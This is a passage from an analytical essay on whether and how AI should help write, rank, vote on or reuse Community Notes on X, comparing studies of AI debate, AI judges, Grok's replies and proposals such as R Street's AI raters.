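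But the comparison is unfair to the single adviser, which was wrong half the time, because few people would use an adviser that unreliable. In the detailed results, participants ended up correct in about 84% of sessions when the adviser argued for the truth and 37% when it argued for a falsehood. If an adviser is right with probability *p*, people's expected accuracy is 0.84*p* + 0.37(1 − *p*), which equals the debate's 70% when *p* is about 0.70. A single adviser that was right more often than that would have served these people better than the debate did, assuming its honest mistakes were about as persuasive as the falsehoods it was assigned to argue.

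Debate should therefore be most useful when models often get the type of claim wrong, or when the adviser may favour the note because a similar model wrote it. Si and colleagues likewise found that seeing both sides helped people reject ChatGPT's errors but gave them no overall advantage over reading sources.

Time is a practical obstacle. Each session in the COVID study took about 11 minutes, as long as seven ordinary ratings. X could save time by generating one debate per note for every rater to read, and by reserving debates for difficult claims.

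Raters would still control the result, but the debate could mislead them. Both models might miss the same fact, especially on breaking news, where they would lack the reference material that Rahman and colleagues supplied. A model assigned to attack every note could also raise clever but unfounded doubts about good ones. Because a minority of one camp can block a note, a few such doubts could be enough to hide it.

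### AI votes that count for less

The R Street Institute would go further and let AI rate notes. It proposes several AI raters, trained on past human ratings to represent different political perspectives. Their votes would count less than people's and be labeled in the public data, and X would periodically review their quality. They would also sort the queue so that promising notes reached human raters sooner.

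A low weight per vote does not limit AI's influence if X can add as many AI raters as it likes. In the toy model with two imaginary raters, six unanimous approvals from people give a note a score of 0.375, so it stays hidden. If eight AI raters, each with a quarter of a vote, also approve, together they count as much as two people. The score rises to (8 × 1 + 2 × 0.5) ÷ 10 − 0.5, or 0.40, and X shows the note. To keep people in control, X would have to cap the combined weight of AI votes on each note and still require enough human approval from both sides.

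It is also doubtful whether simulated conservatives and liberals can vote on behalf of real ones. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the politics, age, education and COVID beliefs of each human participant, then had it judge the same claims. After a debate, it reached the same answer as its human counterpart 66% of the time, slightly less often than GPT-4o without a profile (68%; guessing would have given 50%). The simulated participants were more accurate than the real ones, with up to 78.5% of answers correct compared with 70.1%, but they were poor substitutes for them in a system meant to find out what both sides accept.

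Human voting also has serious weaknesses. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) examines them with simulated ratings of 20,000 notes by 10,750 raters, based on the programme's real voting patterns. Human raters were recruited through a Telegram channel for the note on Jacqueline Kennedy, which could not happen with an AI rater. But whoever controlled the model could change all of its votes at once, and note writers could test thousands of wordings on a similar model until they found one it rated highly.

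Using AI only to sort the queue is safer, because every vote would still come from a person. The Community Writer's filters already do something like this for its own drafts, but R Street's AI raters would also rank notes by volunteers and rival developers. If the AI wrongly ranked a note low, few people would see it and it would probably stay undecided, which would make the ranking look correct. To detect such mistakes, X would have to keep sending some notes to human raters at random.

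### How closely AI judges match people

Whether AI should get a vote depends on how good its judgements are, and most studies measure this by comparing them with people's. In *GITSEARCH*, Singh, Jaidka and colleagues (2026) built a note-writing system that first lists what a post leaves unproven or unclear and then searches for that information. They had GPT-5.2 score notes for helpfulness and compared its scores with those of two human evaluators on 300 notes. The rank correlation was 0.45, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. A second measure in the study implies that when the model and an evaluator each preferred one of two notes, they chose the same one about 70% of the time or slightly more.

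That is moderate agreement at best, but GPT-5.2 could not search the web and judged each note against a human-written reference note, so it may have undervalued good notes that used different evidence. On posts where both systems could work, it scored GitSearch and a simplified version of Supernotes almost the same, with averages of 3.22 and 3.13 out of 5. The human evaluators preferred GitSearch in 81% of comparisons. They were researchers rather than contributors on X, so their preferences may not match those of raters either.

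Training an AI judge on the crowd's past verdicts makes it agree with the crowd more often. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a model called HealthJudge on health notes that the crowd had found helpful or unhelpful. On 1,000 new examples, its accuracy averaged 81% across the two kinds of note, compared with 74% for GPT-4.1, an older general model. These figures are for notes with a clear verdict, but a judge would be most useful for notes without one.

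*Better with Experience* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a higher figure. The researchers asked GPT-4.1 to choose the better of two health notes, and its choice matched that of the majority of human evaluators, who did not know its choice, 91% of the time. In a separate check, people who could read the model's reasons accepted 98% of its choices. The two checks differ in other ways, but automation bias may explain part of the gap, because people given a plausible explanation have less reason to form their own view.

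Fu and colleagues also used an AI judge to assess their system's new notes on posts where the crowd had reached no verdict. The judge rated notes helpful for 82% of these posts, but no raters on X had voted on the notes. Results on the live programme suggest caution, because X shows only about one in ten of the Community Writer's notes, although all of them passed a filter that predicts people's approval. Many of the others never get enough ratings, so the filter is not necessarily wrong about them. But if X had published every note that passed its filters, most of the notes on display would not have had people's approval.

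Even close agreement with raters would not show that an AI judge is accurate. Suppose the crowd gives the right verdict on 90 of 100 notes, and the judge agrees with the crowd on 90. If the ten disagreements are exactly the crowd's ten mistakes, the judge is right every time. If all ten are on notes the crowd judged correctly, the judge is right on only 80. A judge that agreed with the crowd on all 100 would copy its ten mistakes and be right on 90, and training a judge to predict ratings pushes it towards this outcome. Only comparison with notes that experts have checked could distinguish these cases.

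### Reusing an approved note

Once people approve a correction, software could attach it to other posts that repeat the claim. X and Meta already do this for matching images or nearly identical posts. Li and colleagues suggest extending it to claims that reappear in different words or with a different picture.

People would still decide whether the original note was good, but a program would decide where else it applied, and it could make many more decisions than people do. Contributors approved about 3,600 of the Community Writer's notes in June 2026. If software had reused each one on ten more posts and 98% of the matches had been right, 720 posts would have carried a note that did not apply to them. Any false note that contributors had approved would also have appeared on ten more posts.

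Rewriting notes to fit new posts would be riskier. If a model takes a note explaining how one county reports its votes and changes the county's name, the result is a new factual claim that nobody has approved. Li and colleagues leave open whether AI should make even minor edits by itself. They also ask whether reused notes should carry a label, and whether users should be able to vote against a match without voting against the note.

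A separate vote on the match would keep people involved while adding little work. Someone who sees the approved note and the new post together only has to decide whether they concern the same claim, which should take much less time than checking the sources again. But the proposal includes no field results, so the error rate of such matching on X is unknown. A trial would have to count both the posts that wrongly received a note and the extra posts that notes reached.

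### Answers that nobody approves

Grok already answers users' questions about posts on X publicly, without anyone checking the answers first. Wack and Warren compared these replies with Community Notes on 29,294 posts from January and February 2026. X showed a note on 968 of the posts, or 3.3%, while Grok gave about thirty answers for every post with a displayed note. Grok typically answered in 59 seconds, while the median displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok.

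Grok can also confirm that a post is true, which a displayed note cannot do. When it gave a clear verdict, it rated the post true 51.4% of the time. Contributors wrote 2,981 notes confirming posts in this sample, but X's rules kept all of them hidden. Raters marked those notes helpful more often than notes that labeled a post misleading (60.6% against 50.0%). X could display these confirming notes when people on both sides approve them, which could provide many of the same confirmations without giving AI any part in the decision.

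The evidence on Grok's accuracy is mixed. Wack and Warren cite a study by Renault and colleagues in which three professional fact-checkers judged 188 posts. An older version, Grok-3, agreed with a fact-checker about as often (57.9% of the time) as the fact-checkers agreed with one another (59.3%). But because the fact-checkers agreed so little, their judgments are a poor standard for measuring accuracy.

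Wack and Warren's data include about 800 posts that had both a displayed note from the crowd and a clear verdict from Grok. Grok had called roughly 150 of these posts true. More than a third of the notes on those 150 posts added context or corrected a detail without disputing the main claim. In most of the other cases, Grok and the crowd probably contradicted each other, and the data do not show which was right.

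Readers often have little to check Grok's answers against, because only 30.4% of the answers named a source or gave a link, whereas every AI-written note in the R Street Institute's data had at least one. Indicator's *who gets grokked the most* advises against relying on Grok for a single fast-moving story or for images of conflict, though it cites research suggesting that Grok may be right more often than wrong over many cases. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes its difficulties while fake footage of strikes and recycled war images were spreading. On the No Kings clip, Grok repeated the false date from an AI draft that people had not approved.

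Small audiences limit the damage from wrong replies. Bobek and colleagues found that the median reply had 44 views, far fewer than a note under a popular post would get. But a screenshot of a reply can spread much further, and raters cannot remove a wrong reply as they can a note.

Grokipedia, the online encyclopedia from Musk's AI company, gives AI more control over what is published. Grok writes the articles and accepts or rejects the corrections readers suggest. On Collaborative Notes, Grok also decides which suggestions to adopt, but people still vote on the result, which Grokipedia readers cannot do. If Grok made a mistake because it relied on a bad source, it may rely on the same source when it reviews the correction.

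### When each side would be right

Letting AI vote would be justified if AI approved fewer wrong notes than people do without rejecting more correct ones. Experts could test this by auditing a set of drafts and comparing their findings with the ratings of AI judges and human raters. The drafts would need to have passed the Community Writer's filters, because those are the ones AI would vote on. A model from a different company might do better than another version of Grok, because it would be less likely to make the same mistakes as the writer.

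Keeping the vote with people would be right if they catch errors that AI judges miss, or if readers believe notes mainly because people on both sides approved them. Neither has been established. If raters are worse than AI judges at spotting errors and readers don't care who approved a note, relying on people alone would mostly cause delay. The shortage of ratings alone would not justify AI votes, because X could first direct more of its existing raters' effort to neglected notes.

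Whether AI should have a vote may also depend on the subject. On scams and recycled videos, people on both sides usually agree once they see the evidence, so an accurate AI judge could save hours without overruling anyone. On election rumours, one side may reject any correction, so even a quick and accurate AI judge would have to publish notes over that side's objections. People who think accurate corrections should appear anyway have a reason to give AI a vote on those notes, but they would have the same reason to give a panel of experts a vote instead.
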